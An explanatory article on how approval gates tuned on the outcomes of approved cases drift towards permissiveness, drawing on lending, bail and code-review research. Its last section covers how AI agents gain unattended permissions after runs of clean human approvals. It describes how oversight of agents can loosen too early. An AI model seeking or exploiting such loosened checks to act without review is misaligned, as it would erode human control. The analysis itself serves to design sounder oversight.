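# How approval thresholds tuned on their own results become too permissive

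## How an approval gate learns from its own results

An approval gate is any procedure, automatic or human, that approves or rejects cases one by one. Software companies use gates to decide which code changes go live, payment processors to decide which card payments to accept, and mail providers to keep spam out of the inbox. Many organisations adjust how strict their gates are as results come in, because nobody knows the right setting in advance. But the results come almost entirely from cases that the gate approved, and a gate adjusted this way can loosen step by step until it lets through cases its owners would have refused at the start.

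### The feedback loop

The loop has five steps.

1. A case arrives, for instance a programmer's proposed change to an app.
2. The gate gives the case a risk score. A higher score means that the case is more likely to cause harm.
3. The gate compares the score with its threshold, which is the highest risk score it still approves, and approves or rejects the case.
4. An approved case goes ahead and has an outcome: it works, or it causes harm. A rejected case normally has no outcome, so nobody learns whether the rejection was right.
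5. The tuner, meaning the rule or person that changes the threshold in the light of past results, raises it (loosening), lowers it (tightening) or leaves it alone. The next case meets the new threshold.

Meta runs a loop of this kind on its own code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge a code change without waiting for a human reviewer. A machine-learning model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. The score is a percentile, so a threshold of P20 admits only the safest 20% of changes. Each change must also pass a set of fixed checks and a review by a language model. Many changes come from runbooks, which are stored prompts that an AI agent uses to write one particular kind of change. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if, over the last 60 days, it had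 no production incidents, few reverts (changes that engineers later undid), few rejections by humans and some minimum number of completed changes. The default threshold for automated sources is P20, while approved runbooks with strong safety records get P50. A good record therefore leads to a looser threshold, and a runbook may stay blocked because of past reverts while another that makes identical changes proceeds.

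*CCCE* (Parimi, 2026) describes a fuller version of the loop, for an engine that maintains a company's code. Its risk score is a weighted sum of six factors, including the size of the change, the number of projects that depend on it, gaps in test coverage and past failures. Once a week, a learning model compares predictions with outcomes and adjusts the weights, so past results alter the scores as well as the thresholds. Thresholds tighten when automatically approved changes start to fail more often. They are also considered for "safe relaxation" when the queue of changes waiting for a human grows too long. Unlike a rise in failures, a long queue is evidence about workload rather than risk, since it would be just as long if every change in it were dangerous. The paper illustrates the design with three scenarios but gives no measurements, so it is useful as an example of how engineers build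 such loops, but not as evidence of how well this one would run.

Outside code review, the loop differs mainly in what counts as a case and what counts as an outcome. When a company updates a machine-learning model already in use, the case is the new version. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, a manual page for Google's machine-learning software, describes a gate that compares the new version with a baseline, such as the version in service, and clears it for release if it meets criteria the developers chose. In medicine, the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, reviews a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device once under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for each change in the plan. For card payments, Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes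 risk scores from 0 to 99, a default rule that blocks payments scoring 75 or more, and models that learn from the payments merchants report as fraudulent. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, explains that Gmail's filters learn when users mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail.

A tuner can drift towards permissiveness only if it can loosen the threshold past the point where its owners set it. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a tuner that can't do this. Its "dynamic risk thresholds" only tighten from the merchant's own setting, to block extra payments while fraudsters are attacking the merchant, and return to that setting afterwards.

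### Two errors, and who notices them

A gate can approve a case it should have rejected, which is a false approval, or reject a case that would have been fine, which is a false rejection. With the same scoring method, moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, trained models to flag risky code changes at Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video. They tested the models on 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had led to incidents. The best model caught about 79% of the risky changes, and about 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, so it missed roughly 32 risky changes and flagged about nine harmless ones. The team flagged any change with a predicted risk above 0.2 because the usual cut-off of 0.5 missed too many risky ones. They could count both kinds of error because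 they knew whether each change had led to an incident. When a gate is in use, nobody can learn this about the changes it blocks, because they are never deployed.

False rejections are noticed quickly, because somebody is waiting for the rejected change, payment or message and knows it has not gone through. Prime Video is an extreme case, because during big live broadcasts it has relied on deployment freezes, which block every change whatever its risk. Kurup and colleagues report that this led to late features, a growing pile of pending changes, special handling for urgent updates and a good deal of tedious work for developers. Stripe explains that a merchant who recognises a wrongly blocked customer can put that customer's card or email address on an allow list, so that the next attempt is not blocked. According to Kumaran, retailers, nonprofit organisations and political groups that send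 bulk mail ask Gmail about its filters.

False approvals are easy to miss. A fraudulent payment looks like a good sale until the cardholder disputes it, and sometimes no dispute reaches the merchant because, according to Stripe, some card issuers resolve fraud internally and do not report it to the card network. Even a visible failure can be hard to trace to the approval that caused it. Kurup and colleagues built their data from 377 incident reports whose formats varied from team to team, using a language model to extract the code changes responsible and having experts check the links by hand. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that operators will count a failure they discover after the review window as a success unless they attach late outcomes to the original decision.

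So the tuner receives complaints about strictness promptly, but evidence of laxity arrives late and incomplete. The complaints may still be right. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reported in 2019 that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows delivery, and it found no evidence that a more formal external process is associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the idea that heavy approval raises risk, because teams respond by releasing larger batches less often. These findings apply to gates whose reviewers are far removed from the work, and DORA recommends replacing them with peer review and automated tests, which are also gates. Even so, an owner who loosens a gate under pressure may be doing the right thing.

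### Permissive drift and what resembles it

Permissive drift is loosening that raises the harm approved above what the owners meant to tolerate, without a decision to tolerate more. It appears as a rising line on a chart of approval rates, but at least two other things can produce the same line.

An approval rate can rise because people submit better work. If programmers begin to send smaller and better-tested changes, more of them will score below an unchanged threshold, and the gate will approve a larger share even though it is as strict as before. The rate can also rise because someone deliberately decides to accept more risk. Stripe lets merchants choose a setting between "Maximize protection" and "Maximize revenue". When a merchant changes it, Stripe shows the projected effect on fraud and accepted payments, based on the last four months of data. A merchant who moves towards revenue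 will probably approve more fraud, but has seen the estimated effect and agreed to it.

To tell these apart, an owner has to compare the harm among marginal cases, the riskiest ones still approved, with the stated tolerance. If submissions have improved and the threshold hasn't moved, harm among marginal cases stays about the same. If the owners deliberately loosened the threshold, that harm rises, but they have also raised their stated tolerance. If the cause is permissive drift, the harm rises above a tolerance that nobody has changed. The comparison only works if the owners wrote the tolerance down in a form that someone can check, such as the highest chance of harm they will accept in any single approved case. If they wrote nothing down, almost any loosening can later look like a deliberate decision.

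The threshold's percentile is a poor substitute for this measurement. Suppose a company approves the safest half of its changes and recalculates the percentiles on each month's submissions. If submissions become riskier overall, the safest half becomes riskier too, but the threshold stays at P50.

Average harm across all approved cases is a poor substitute because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the threshold. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it is well known from research on discrimination. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers from another 64%, although both faced the same threshold, because the groups contain different mixes of safe and doubtful applicants. *The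 Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice.

More encouragingly, Gaebler and Goel also prove that if one group has both a higher approval rate and worse outcomes among its approved members, that group faced a looser threshold, under an assumption about the mix of risks in each group. The theorem is about groups of people, but it also applies to two periods of one gate. Under the same assumption, if the approval rate and the harm per approval have both risen, the gate has become looser. If the gate were no looser than before, safer submissions would not have raised the harm per approval, and riskier submissions would not have raised the approval rate. Jarmak arrives at a similar rule from practice. When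 reviewers approve a growing share of an AI agent's actions unmodified while rollbacks also increase, that is evidence against giving the agent more authority.

The test assumes that as risk increases, the share of cases from the later period only rises or only falls. Gaebler and Goel found this approximately true in data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and police searches. The assumption can fail when decision-makers separate good cases from bad more sharply in one group than in the other, so a company that replaced its scoring model between the two periods should not rely on the test. If submissions improve while the threshold loosens, approvals rise but average harm may hold steady or fall. If it does, the test is inconclusive, even though the marginal cases have become worse. The test also detects only looser thresholds, not missing decisions. It is therefore worth measuring harm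 among marginal cases directly, which organisations do not always do. When Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold from P25 to P50, Adams and colleagues reported incident and revert rates for all of the roughly 535,000 reviewed changes together, but not separately for those between the two thresholds.

### An example with ten bands

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 code changes a week. Its gate sorts them by risk score into ten bands of 100. The chance that a change causes harm doubles from each band to the next, from 0.01% in band 1 to 5.12% in band 10.

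| Band | Chance of harm per change | Expected harms a week in this band | Expected harms a week if the gate approves up to this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.32% | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.64% | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.28% | 1.28 | 2.55 |
| 9 | 2.56% | 2.56 | 5.11 |
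| 10 | 5.12% | 5.12 | 10.23 |

The table's figures are tidier than real ones but plausible. Across all ten bands, about 1% of changes cause harm; at Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues put the share of changes that lead to incidents at about 5%. Band 10 holds half of the expected harm. Adams and colleagues give an example in which their risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Harm was less concentrated in the top scores of an earlier Meta model. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that blocking the riskiest 10% of changes with this baseline model caught 27.9% of severe faults, and blocking the riskiest 50% caught 84.6%, compared with 97% for the upper five bands in the table. A real gate may therefore have more harm among its low-scoring changes than this one does.

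At the start, the company's gate approves changes in bands 1 to 3 and rejects the rest. It approves 300 changes a week, which are expected to cause 0.07 harms, or about one every 14 weeks. The marginal cases are in band 3, where one change in 2,500 causes harm. The owners chose this setting and regard that level of risk as acceptable. The tuner has only the outcomes of the changes that the gate approves, not the table.

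## Why rejected cases teach the gate nothing

Even after ten years, the company in the ten-band example would have no outcomes for bands 4 to 10. Its data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes (the labels) exist only for approved cases. The missing outcomes by themselves make a gate too strict, and it becomes too permissive only if there is some other fault.

### What the record can show

Let X stand for everything the company records about a case, s(X) for its risk score and t for the threshold. Let Y be 1 if the case would cause harm once approved, and 0 otherwise. The gate approves the case when s(X) ≤ t, and the company learns Y only for approved cases. The company wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of harm for any case with features X. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that a model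 trained on such data estimates P(Y = 1 | X, approved) instead.

Below the threshold, the two quantities are the same as long as approval depends only on X. The company can then estimate the harm rate in each of bands 1 to 3 without bias, given enough changes. The quantities differ when reviewers use information that nobody records. Suppose engineers also read the changes in band 3 and hold back the ones that look careless. The approved changes in band 3 will then cause less harm than band 3 as a whole would. If the company stopped these readings because of the good record, the harm rate would rise above the recorded one.

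There is no data above the threshold to estimate from. The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample gives extra weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones, but it works only if every kind of case had some chance of approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting the defendants whom judges did release can't show how ineligible defendants would have behaved if released.

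Past data can test a stricter rule but not a looser one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls facing this problem as a student consultant to a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had made, but there were no records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have made. Without further assumptions, D'Amour explains, an analyst can only put bounds on the new system's performance, and the gap between those bounds is proportional to the share of cases that the old system rejected and the new one would approve.

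The bounds are almost useless to the company. Its records show that tightening to band 2 would block 100 changes a week and prevent about 0.04 harms. But they show only that loosening to band 4 would allow 100 extra changes a week and cause between 0 and 100 harms, although the true figure is 0.08.

### Apples, loans and bail

This problem has different names in different fields, and computer scientists call it apple tasting. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects items one by one and gets feedback only on those it accepts. A taster who bites into a rotten apple finds out at once, but never learns whether a discarded apple was good. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, contrast this with the better-known bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among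 slot machines and always sees what the chosen machine pays. An apple taster who rejects a good apple also incurs a loss, but doesn't see it.

The theory puts a price on the missing feedback. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false approvals and M₋ false rejections if it heard the truth about every item. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues recount in *Apple Tasting* (2023), Helmbold and colleagues showed how to turn it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over T items is at most

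M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

The formula multiplies the number of false rejections but leaves the number of false approvals unchanged. With 10 of each and 10,000 items, the guarantee worsens from 20 mistakes to about 642. Even that guarantee requires the learner to occasionally accept, at random, an item it would otherwise have rejected.

Raman and colleagues also use two cases to show where the difficulty lies. If exactly one kind of apple is bad, a learner can taste everything until it finds the bad kind and avoid that kind afterwards, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, the learner must either taste many bad apples to find it or risk always throwing it away. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples, whatever strategy the learner uses.

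Most gates apply a fixed rule without randomness, but until recently nearly all known apple-tasting methods were randomised. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, constructed the first widely applicable deterministic method, and its guaranteed limit on mistakes also grows at about the square root of T. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found that letting the learner choose which apple to pick up next slows the growth of mistakes for some tasks, but for others mistakes still grow at about the square root of T.

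Lenders use the term reject inference for attempts to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests such attempts on unusually good data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The researchers tried nine ways of correcting a scoring model for the missing applicants, and only four did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst was to count every rejected applicant as a defaulter. The best was the researchers' own method, which adds only those rejected applicants who are not too different from the accepted ones and whose outcomes can be predicted with confidence. It lowered the share of bad loans among accepted applicants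 from 23.9% to 22.1%, and the researchers conclude that reject inference has only modest potential.

Lenders have an advantage over most other owners of gates because credit reports can show how rejected applicants repaid other debts, while a blocked code change leaves no such record. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, uses these reports to follow rejected applicants. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and rejected applicants defaulted more often.

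The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's applications is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. This makes it hard to compare judges with an algorithm that would release different defendants. The paper proposes a method that uses differences in leniency among judges.

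### The strictness trap

A learner that only exploits its data approves the cases it currently estimates to be safe enough and rejects the rest. If it underestimates the risk of some kind of case, it approves those cases, some of them cause harm, and its estimate rises. If it overestimates the risk, it rejects the cases, sees no more outcomes from them and keeps the wrong estimate. So it corrects its false approvals but not its false rejections, and the errors that last make it too strict.

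Bad luck alone can close a safe band. Suppose the company's tuner closes any band that has caused more than one harm per 1,000 changes over four weeks. Band 3 causes one harm per 2,500 changes on average, but it supplies only 400 changes in four weeks, so a single harm gives a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 and closes the band. The chance of this is about 15% in any four weeks and about 88% over a year. Once the band is closed, it produces no outcomes that could show the mistake.

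*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that repeated retraining can lead to the worst result the model allows. In the paper's example, every loan applicant would repay. Applicants differ in one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to an upper limit B. It gives each applicant the score θx and estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), which rises with the score. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

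If the lender could see every outcome, it would choose θ to minimise the average prediction error,

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This expression rises with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then scores 0 and gets a loan.

Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. Applicants with x = −1 score below 0, so the lender accepts only the 10% with x = 1, all of whom repay. When it retrains on these borrowers, the error is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so training raises θ to its limit B. The next round accepts the same 10%, so θ stays at B. If B is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the people the lender accepts and a 5% chance for those it rejects, even though all of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's records show no sign of this error, because every borrower has repaid.

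The example is artificial. Its model has only one adjustable number, so it cannot score one group higher without scoring the other lower. A model with more adjustable numbers might avoid this problem. The example shows how badly retraining on accepted cases can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### When it pays to stop looking

A learner that plans ahead will accept some doubtful cases to learn from them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long it should do so in the simplest case, where all cases look alike. An accepted case gives a reward of 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, and a rejected case gives 0. Accepting therefore gives a positive reward on average if the success rate is above c, but the learner doesn't know the success rate. It starts with a prior guess, which counts as a few imaginary observations, and updates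 it after each outcome. It also discounts future rewards by a factor γ per case.

After n observations with an estimated success rate p, the value of the learner's position is

V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p × V(n+1, (np+1)/(n+1)) + (1−p) × V(n+1, np/(n+1))]}.

The 0 is the value of rejecting. The second term is the expected gain or loss on the next case, plus the value of the position after a success or a failure. This is an optimal stopping problem, and the best policy is to accept as long as the second term is positive. Once it is not, the learner rejects the case. Rejecting produces no new outcome, so the next calculation is the same and the learner rejects every case after that.

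The learner should be most lenient at the start. Wei proves that the minimum estimated success rate it should require for accepting starts below c and rises towards c as observations accumulate. Suppose accepting is worthwhile only if at least 80% of cases succeed, γ is 0.99, and the learner starts with no information about the success rate, so it estimates 50%. It expects to lose 0.3 on the first case but should accept it anyway, because it may discover a group worth accepting for a long time.

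An unlucky run of failures can still make this learner stop accepting cases from a group that was worth accepting. Under Wei's assumptions that is a reasonable risk, because the expected loss from further trials would exceed the expected gain. This result depends on discounting future rewards. Wei shows that a learner that maximizes only its average reward over an endless future should never stop completely, whatever its estimate.

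In this model, a group of cases can go from accepted to rejected but never back. A company that opens a new risk band because the old bands have done well is therefore assuming that results in one group are evidence about another. The model leaves out this assumption, though it may be true.

### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to make such an assumption explicit. Their method trains on real outcomes for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, the lender supplies a range for the probability of repayment, and training penalizes the model by roughly its error at whichever end of the range makes that error larger. When the range is wide, this penalizes confident predictions in either direction. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter would instead favor a model that predicts default for them.

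A range from 0 to 1 always contains an applicant's probability of repayment, but it is uninformative. To narrow it, the lender assumes that this probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants. If accepted applicants of one type repay with probability a, then a rejected applicant at distance d from them repays with a probability between a − Ld and a + Ld.

The company could make a similar assumption about its risk bands, for instance that the chance of harm at most triples from one band to the next. Since band 3 has a rate of 0.04%, the rate in band 4 could then be at most 0.12%, which is a useful limit. The limit for band 10 would be 87%, which is too high to be useful, so an assumption of this kind helps most just beyond the threshold.

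If retraining with every outcome visible would settle on a stable model, worst-case retraining is guaranteed to end up within a bounded distance of that model. The bound gets tighter as the ranges narrow and as the lender rejects fewer people. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that worst-case retraining itself settles on a stable model. The lender also cannot learn L from accepted applicants, because everyone else's outcomes could be different without changing the outcomes of those accepted.

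They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on US credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average range for rejected applicants shrank to between 0.16 and 0.24, and the prediction error came close to that of a lender who could see every outcome. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds instead of only the latest gave almost the same results as the naive method, so more data of the same kind did not help.

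In these runs the lender knew the true value of L, 0.15. Setting L up to 50% too high or too low left the error at 0.336. When the researchers estimated L from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, the estimate was nearly twice the true value, but the error rose by only 0.001. These results are good, but the case was easy because the simulated applicants differed only in their credit score and which of two groups they belonged to. It is much less clear what it means for two code changes to be close together than for two of these applicants.

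### What permissive drift needs besides missing outcomes

A tuner loosens the threshold too far only if it draws a wrong conclusion about cases it has no outcomes for, or misses harm in cases it approved. The simplest wrong conclusion is that all cases would succeed at the same rate as the approved ones.

In the ten-band example, the 300 approved changes cause 0.07 harms a week, or 0.023% per change. If the other 700 changes were equally safe, approving all 1,000 would cause 0.23 harms a week. It would actually cause 10.23, about 44 times as many. Opening one band at a time makes each mistake smaller, but the average harm rate of approved changes still predicts the next band's rate poorly, and the prediction gets worse as the gate loosens.

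| Gate approves up to | Average harm among approved changes | Actual harm in the next band | Actual harm as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 3 | 0.023% | 0.08% | 3.4 |
| Band 5 | 0.062% | 0.32% | 5.2 |
| Band 7 | 0.18% | 1.28% | 7.1 |
| Band 9 | 0.57% | 5.12% | 9.0 |

This mistake causes limited drift if the company records every harm. The owners accepted a risk of 0.04% in their riskiest approved band. Suppose the tuner instead opens bands as long as the average risk stays below 0.04%. The average is 0.0375% with band 4 open and 0.062% with band 5 open, so the tuner stops at band 4, where the risk is twice what the owners accepted. The harm in the new bands eventually stops the loosening, but at 0.15 harms a week it takes many months to measure.

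Kozodoi and colleagues measured how misleading it can be for a lender to test a scoring model only on applicants it accepted in the past. In their simulation, such a test predicted that 1.4% of newly accepted loans would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. On Monedo's real loans, where roughly 24% of accepted loans went bad, the test's typical error was much smaller, about 3.6 percentage points.

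A tuner may instead extrapolate the trend in the approved cases beyond the threshold. This is better than assuming all cases are alike, but the result depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line fitted to the true rates in bands 1 to 3 is within 0.004 percentage points of them throughout those bands. At 100 changes a week in each band, it would take many decades of outcomes to distinguish the line from the true doubling curve. For band 10, the line predicts a harm rate of 0.14%, but the true rate is 5.12%.

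Extrapolation can also be too strict, as it was for the lender whose applicants would all have repaid. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for such errors in records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff learn the outcomes only of the calls they investigate. The investigated calls are the riskier ones, so extrapolating carelessly from them should overestimate the risk of the rest. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on the investigated calls overestimated the risk of calls that staff had confidently and correctly set aside. On the real data, the model gave such calls low risk scores, in agreement with the staff.

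A gate can become too permissive even when its tuner reasons correctly, if harm goes unrecorded. The strictness trap depends on a learner noticing its false approvals, since it otherwise has no reason to tighten. Suppose only one in ten of the harms caused by the company's changes is recorded. The tuner opens one band at a time, judges it alone, and closes it again if its recorded harm rate is above the 0.04% that the owners accepted. The recorded rates for bands 4, 5 and 6 are 0.008%, 0.016% and 0.032%, so all three stay open. Band 7's is 0.064%, so the tuner closes it. The gate now lets through 0.63 harms a week instead of 0.07, nine times as many, although the recorded rate of every open band is within the limit. A harm reported months late has the same effect until the report arrives.

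## How update rules turn good results into looser thresholds

A tuner can loosen a gate too far even with a complete and prompt record of every approved case, because its update rule may be at fault. An update rule moves the threshold in response to some result. Its resting point is the setting at which loosening and tightening balance on average. Owners choose which result the rule uses and how far it moves the threshold, but they may never work out the resting point, which can be much looser than the threshold they started with.

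### The step rule

The simplest rule moves the threshold after every approved case. It raises the threshold by a small amount a if the case causes no harm and lowers it by a larger amount b if the case does. If a share p of approved cases cause harm, the average move per approved case is

(1 − p) × a − p × b.

The expected change in the threshold is zero when p, the harm rate among approved cases, equals a/(a + b). The threshold tends to rise when p is lower and fall when p is higher, so it settles at the level that produces this rate. If some harm goes unreported, the true rate is higher.

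Suppose the company in the ten-band example lowers its threshold by one band after each harm and raises it by 1/999 of a band after each harmless approval. Then a/(a + b) is 0.1%. With bands 1 to 3 open, 300 approvals a week raise the threshold by about 0.3 bands, and an average of 0.07 harms a week lowers it by 0.07 bands. At its average speed, the threshold passes through bands 4 and 5 in about nine weeks, then settles most of the way through band 6. The gate then lets through nearly 0.6 harms a week, about eight times as many as at the start.

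It is easy to choose a and b badly. Even a penalty ten times as large as the reward is too small, because it puts the resting point at 1/11, or 9.1%. If the company approved everything, only 1.02% of its changes would cause harm, so this rule would open all ten bands. Any penalty less than about 97 times the reward would do the same, unless a floor stopped it.

### Average harm and marginal harm

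A company that picks 0.1% may mean that no approved change should have more than a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The step rule instead holds the average chance across all approved changes near 0.1%. With six bands approved, the average is 0.105%, but a change in band 6 has a 0.32% chance of causing harm. The average stays low because the many safe changes in the lower bands offset the risky ones.

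Extra harmless cases also loosen the gate. Suppose the company starts receiving another 1,000 harmless changes a week, such as automatic corrections to comments, and approves them all. They lower the average harm rate among approved changes, so the step rule with a 0.1% target now settles in band 8 instead of band 6. The chance of harm in the riskiest approved changes rises from 0.32% to 1.28%, even though the newly approved bands are no safer than before.

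Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback*. Their rule decides whether to treat each person who arrives, and a treatment counts as a failure, or error, if the person's outcome is no better than a benchmark for similar untreated people. After each person the rule selects for treatment, the cutoff moves up by η × α if the treatment succeeded and down by η × (1 − α) if it failed, where α is the target error rate and η is a step size that shrinks over time. This is the step rule again, with a/(a + b) equal to α. Under their assumptions, the error rate among treated people converges to α, while the cutoff converges to a risk above α.

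Gu and colleagues aim for this because that cutoff treats as many people as possible while keeping the average error rate at α. Limiting the average is sensible for an owner who wants to approve a lot and cares about the overall failure rate, but it's wrong for one who thinks each approval should be worth its own risk, since a safe change doesn't help the users harmed by another.

The step rule can hold marginal harm steady if the tuner moves the threshold only after outcomes in the riskiest open band. But a tuner that relies on band 3 alone is slow, because that band causes about one harm every 25 weeks and so provides little evidence.

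### A month without harm

A clean-run rule loosens the gate after a run of good results. Under the monthly version, the company opens one more band if four weeks pass without harm and otherwise closes the riskiest open band. The decision depends only on whether any harm occurred, so one harm counts the same as ten. Suppose the company records every harm immediately, starts with three bands open and never closes band 1.

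With three bands open, the expected number of harms in four weeks is 0.28. If harms occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.28), or 76%. So the gate will probably loosen after the first month, and it has a 41% chance of having five bands open after two months. The table gives the odds for each setting and the share of months the gate would spend there in the long run.

| Bands open | Chance of a month without harm | Share of months in the long run | Average harm among approved changes | Harm in the riskiest open band |
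|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 6% | 0.015% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 76% | 21% | 0.023% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 0.038% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 29% | 27% | 0.062% | 0.16% |
| 6 | 8% | 9% | 0.105% | 0.32% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.18% | 0.64% |

The gate usually has four or five bands open, because the chance of a clean month is above half with four open and below half with five. It is looser than the owners' original setting in about 72% of months. Averaged over all months, it lets through 0.22 harms a week, about three times the original 0.07, although nobody decided to accept that increase. The drift is limited because harms close bands again.

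The length of the review window determines where the gate settles. A clean window and a harmful one are equally likely when the expected number of harms per window is about 0.69, so the gate hovers near the level that produces that number, whether or not the owners find it acceptable. With weekly reviews, the company's gate would hover around six or seven bands, compared with two or three if reviews came every twelve weeks. A manager who switched from quarterly to weekly reviews to monitor the gate more closely would therefore make it much looser.

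The number of cases matters in the same way. A smaller company with the same mix of risks but only 100 changes a week would have far more clean months, and under the four-week rule its gate would hover around seven or eight bands. Its riskiest approved changes would each be about eight times as likely to cause harm as the larger company's, only because it has fewer chances to see harm.

### What zero failures prove

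If each of N independent cases causes harm with probability ε, the chance that none of them does is (1 − ε)^N. At 95% confidence, a record with no harm rules out every ε that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest ε it doesn't rule out is about 3/N, an approximation known as the rule of three. To support a claim that the harm rate is at most 1%, a company needs 299 cases with no harm, and to support a claim of at most 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

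A clean month with three bands open means 1,200 harmless changes. That rules out average harm rates above 0.25%, but the owners' limit for any one change was 0.04%, so the average rate could still be six times that limit. A clean month is also weak evidence for one setting over another, since it is only 2.6 times as likely with three bands open as with five.

The clean month triggers a decision about band 4 but provides evidence only about bands 1 to 3. To support a limit of 0.04% for band 4 on its own, the company would need 7,488 clean changes from that band, which would take about 75 weeks to collect. The band's true rate is 0.08%, so the company would almost certainly see a harm before reaching that number. The test would give the right answer, but few companies would wait that long.

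### Clean runs and the permissions of AI agents

Some clean-run rules count approvals instead of weeks, and the required count has the same effect as the length of the window. If the company opens a band after 1,000 clean approvals in a row and closes one after each harm, the gate hovers around an average harm rate of 0.069%, or about five open bands. At that rate, 1,000 approvals in a row have about an even chance of being clean.

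If the rule had no tightening step and a harm only reset the count to zero, the gate would keep loosening until every band was open. Runs of 1,000 clean approvals would become rarer as the gate loosened, but another would always come eventually, and nothing would close a band. Starting from three bands, this company would on average have nine open within about six months and all ten in a little over a year and a half.

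A person who has to approve every command an AI agent runs on a computer may soon stop reading them. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a gate that counts consecutive approvals separately for each kind of action on each resource, such as writing documentation in one code repository. A rejection resets the count to zero. When the count reaches N, that kind of action "graduates" and the agent can take it on that resource without asking. Thirteen of the system's 33 kinds of action, including deleting a repository and reading credentials, can never graduate.

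Taneja and Weber show that ten clean approvals, a common choice for N, can't rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9%. That is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the next action will fail. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now put that chance at 1 in 12. But ten approvals are too few to tell an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. By their formula for the length of such runs, an agent with a 25% failure rate would graduate after about 67 reviewed actions on average.

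They propose deriving N from the failure rate the operator will tolerate. A rejection resets the count to zero, so a person should expect to give many more than N approvals.

| Tolerated failure rate | Examples of actions | Clean approvals needed in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Writing documentation or tests, reading files | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 |
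| 2% | Changing business logic or dependencies | 149 | 965 |

The last column assumes that the agent fails exactly as often as the operator tolerates. A more reliable agent needs fewer approvals. One that fails 1% of the time would need about 347, not 965, before it could change business logic unattended. The workload is still heavy. In a trial in which an agent installed add-on packages, each package produced about 2.7 requests to run ordinary shell commands. At that rate, an operator would have to supervise about 143 installations before those requests stopped. Taneja and Weber concede that several hundred approvals are plausible only for frequent actions with minor consequences. For rarer actions, they suggest treating the figures as a guide to what not to automate.

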